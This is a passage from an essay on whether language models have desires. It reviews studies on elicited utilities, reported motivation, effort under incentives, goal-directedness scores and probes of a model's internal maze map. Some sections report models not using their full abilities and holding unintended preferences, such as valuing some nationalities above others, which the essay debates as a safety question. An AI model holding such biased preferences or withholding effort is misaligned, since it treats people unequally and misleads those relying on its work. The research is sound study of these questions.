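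The experiment provides little evidence about desire. In 12 of the 13 decisions, Smolin and Wilder themselves specified the threshold or the stakes, so they didn't have to infer what the model wanted. A model can follow an instruction to treat missed cases as four times as bad as false alarms without caring what happens to any patient.

### Model, persona or conversation

If a chatbot has desires, they could belong to the underlying model, to a single conversation, or to a persona, which is a character that the model may play in many conversations, such as a patient tutor or a rude detective. Suppose two opponents in a debate ask the same chatbot for help in separate conversations. If the model wants to help each of them win, it seems to have inconsistent aims. We could avoid this by attributing each desire to a single conversation instead.

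Smolin and Wilder tested the first two options, again for belief. They had a model reason about a case five separate times, then asked it for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Which piece of reasoning came before the question explained about half of the variation in the model's answers about the same case. It shouldn't have mattered if the belief belonged entirely to the model. They ran the test on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases of each kind.

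An observer could predict a model's decisions to some extent from a different line of reasoning about the same case, but usually did better with the reasoning that accompanied the decision. The decisions therefore depend on both the model and the conversation. A person who thinks through a problem twice may also reach slightly different conclusions, but she can remember the first attempt and notice the conflict, which a chatbot usually can't do across separate conversations.

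Whether we attribute desires to the model or to each conversation affects which desires count as inconsistent. If each conversation has its own desires, helping both debaters in separate conversations is no stranger than two lawyers from one firm wanting different verdicts. But a preference that appears in thousands of separate answers would then belong to thousands of short-lived agents that happen to agree, and it seems more natural to attribute it to the model.

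### Choosing an outcome and working for it

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences of this kind in language models. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, and used the choices to assign each outcome a utility. The larger the difference between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely the model was to choose the one with the higher utility. The models' choices were coherent, and they showed some preferences that nobody had meant to train into the models, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

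Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes included saving 60 giant pandas, saving 1,000 people from a particular country, and enacting various policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

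But a good fit doesn't show that desires produce the models' choices, any more than a representation theorem shows this about people. If a model wants the pandas to survive, that desire should also affect its behavior outside these choices. In particular, it should try harder at a task if it believes that doing the task well will save them.

Zhou and Ackerman therefore gave the models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and what a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without knowing which outcome each was written for, and the majority decided each comparison.

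They also compared prompts that differed in other ways. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that the first kind of entry won, so 50 per cent means no difference.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to try harder against not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
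| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The 51.2 per cent comes from 8,400 pairs of entries. Offering a preferred outcome didn't reliably help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas telling the model to try harder reliably helped in 25. Larger differences in utility didn't help either. Models wrote no better when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake.

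The models don't seem to have been doing their best already, because their entries for preferred outcomes were no better than their ordinary entries, which they easily beat when told to try harder. Letting the models reason before writing an essay didn't help either, so they probably weren't just failing to take in what the outcome meant.

The models may not have believed the story about the sponsor, in which case even a strong desire would have given them little motivation to write well. Zhou and Ackerman can point out that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt made the writing worse, even after they excluded outright refusals, which shows that the models didn't simply ignore the outcomes. But mentioning something harmful might make a model's writing worse because training has made it cautious about such subjects, whether or not it expects the sponsor to pay.

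Unlike a fan who wants her team to have won a match that is already over, the models could apparently affect the outcome they prefer by writing well. Michael Smith's account of desire as a disposition is hard to reconcile with a desire that produces no effort when effort appears to help.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual method of eliciting utilities does not find desires that motivate models the way comparable preferences would motivate an animal. They add that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion seems right about writing quality. The second depends on how people use the models. If someone asks a model which of two countries should receive aid, a bias in its choices could matter even if it never makes the model work harder. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found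 that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

The paper leaves out the latest frontier models because of the cost of testing them. It also allows that preferences might motivate a model in settings it didn't test.

### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result. They compiled 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion, and asked five models to rate their motivation to do each one. The models were older than most of Zhou and Ackerman's: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

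The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second ratings of the same tasks. They also predicted other behaviour. In separate sessions, Nahum and colleagues asked the models to choose one task from a pair and do it. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher, on average, than the other. Another language model scored how well the models did the tasks, and these scores had a correlation of 0.33 with motivation ratings given beforehand and 0.41 with those given afterwards. When giving the later ratings, however, the model could see its own answer and could have been rating how well it had done.

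The results are compatible because the two experiments vary different things. Nahum and colleagues mostly compare one task with another. A model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion may do badly at it because the task can't be done in a single reply, not because the model lacks motivation. Their own analysis suggests that the ratings partly measure ability. When they asked about separate aspects of motivation, mastery and lack of fear formed one factor, which had a correlation of 0.80 with overall motivation. Zhou and Ackerman instead keep the task the same and change only what the model would achieve by doing it well. Similarly, a person could prefer gardening to accountancy, and be better at it, but garden no better when offered a prize she wants.

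In both experiments, a model's stated preferences also predict its choices. In their choice experiment, Nahum and colleagues told the model it would carry out the task it picked, but they stopped it after it had chosen. The choice itself therefore required no effort, much like choosing between pandas and people.

In another experiment, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and added a sentence to the start of the prompt. Offering a $1,000 reward, for example, raised the models' reported motivation, but encouraging sentences affected performance differently in different models. Telling a model that the task was meaningless, or that there was no point in trying hard, reliably worsened its performance. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models respond to direct instructions about effort. However, threatening the loss of money improved effort and performance more than offering a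 reward did in every model except Llama, which fits that finding less well. A prompt about money can therefore affect effort and performance, but this experiment didn't test whether the models' own rankings of outcomes do.

In these experiments, the added sentences changed both reported motivation and performance. Nahum and colleagues think this shows a causal link between motivation and behaviour, but the sentences could have affected each separately, as a cold morning might make someone both complain more and walk faster.

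In the same study, 162 people predicted how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated with the predictions for both humans (0.47) and AI (0.39). For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter. People write a great deal about enjoying such things, so a model could have learned this rating from their writing. An interpretationist could accept the rating as evidence of a desire only if it also helped predict what the model did in other situations.

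### Not doing as well as they can

A model that performs badly may lack ability or may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Unlike the formal measures that only ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, theirs compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

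GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score for acting at random, and R* is the estimated score if the model made full use of its abilities. A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it isn't very good at the task.

In one task, the model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is slightly wrong. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Suppose choosing at random gives a tower of 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm, and the model averages 16 cm. The model's score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

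One study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. In tests that involved measuring blocks, every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

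We might accuse a person who did this of failing to take the means to her own end, but she might also want to finish quickly and be trading one end against the other. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short. The researchers' score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so we can't tell from a low score whether the model has weak goals or competing ones.

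Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, including one in which a tower kept falling and the model could give up or start again. This consistency is useful to an interpretationist because it suggests that how persistently a model pursues a goal depends partly on the model, and not just on the wording of one prompt. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did less well than it seemed capable of doing. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the measure assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tasks used to assess its ability as on the larger ones.

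### Looking for the goal inside

Representationalists need evidence about what happens inside a model when it pursues a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides some. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to navigate simulated mazes to a goal square. They used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of each maze, much as other researchers had done for Othello boards.

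The maps were right about most squares and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but they often missed walls. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available according to its own map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were right on the map, which is the same sort of mistake the woman makes when she sets off for the closed café.

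This suggests that some of the model's failures come from mistaken beliefs and not from a lack of interest in the goal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The real maze predicted the model's moves with about 87 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the map did. The researchers suggest that this is because they reduced each blurry map to a single position for the model and another for the goal. There are also only four possible moves, and often more than one is best, so some wrong moves would fit even an inaccurate map by chance.

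The researchers also changed the model's internal activity to see whether its moves changed. Altering a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the model gave its move. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so it is uncertain whether the decoded map guides the model.

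Some mazes contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. Other mazes had no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In these mazes, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An interpretationist might say that it has a weak desire for keys, or that it mistakenly believes they will be useful. We could also compare it to a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. To choose between these explanations, we could tell the model that the key does nothing and see whether it still goes out of its way to get it.

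A probe that finds the goal square shows where the model represents the goal as being. Even a perfect map of the maze would be more like a belief than a desire, because someone with no interest in reaching the square could represent its position just as well. The researchers could also decode some of the model's upcoming moves, including the next one about two-thirds of the time after the model had finished reasoning. This is closer to finding an intention, but it could equally be the start of a response that the maze triggers directly. To find a desire in the representationalist's sense, they would need to find an internal state that specifies the goal and makes the model choose whatever it represents as leading there. Changing that state alone should make the model head for a different square while its map of the maze stays the same.
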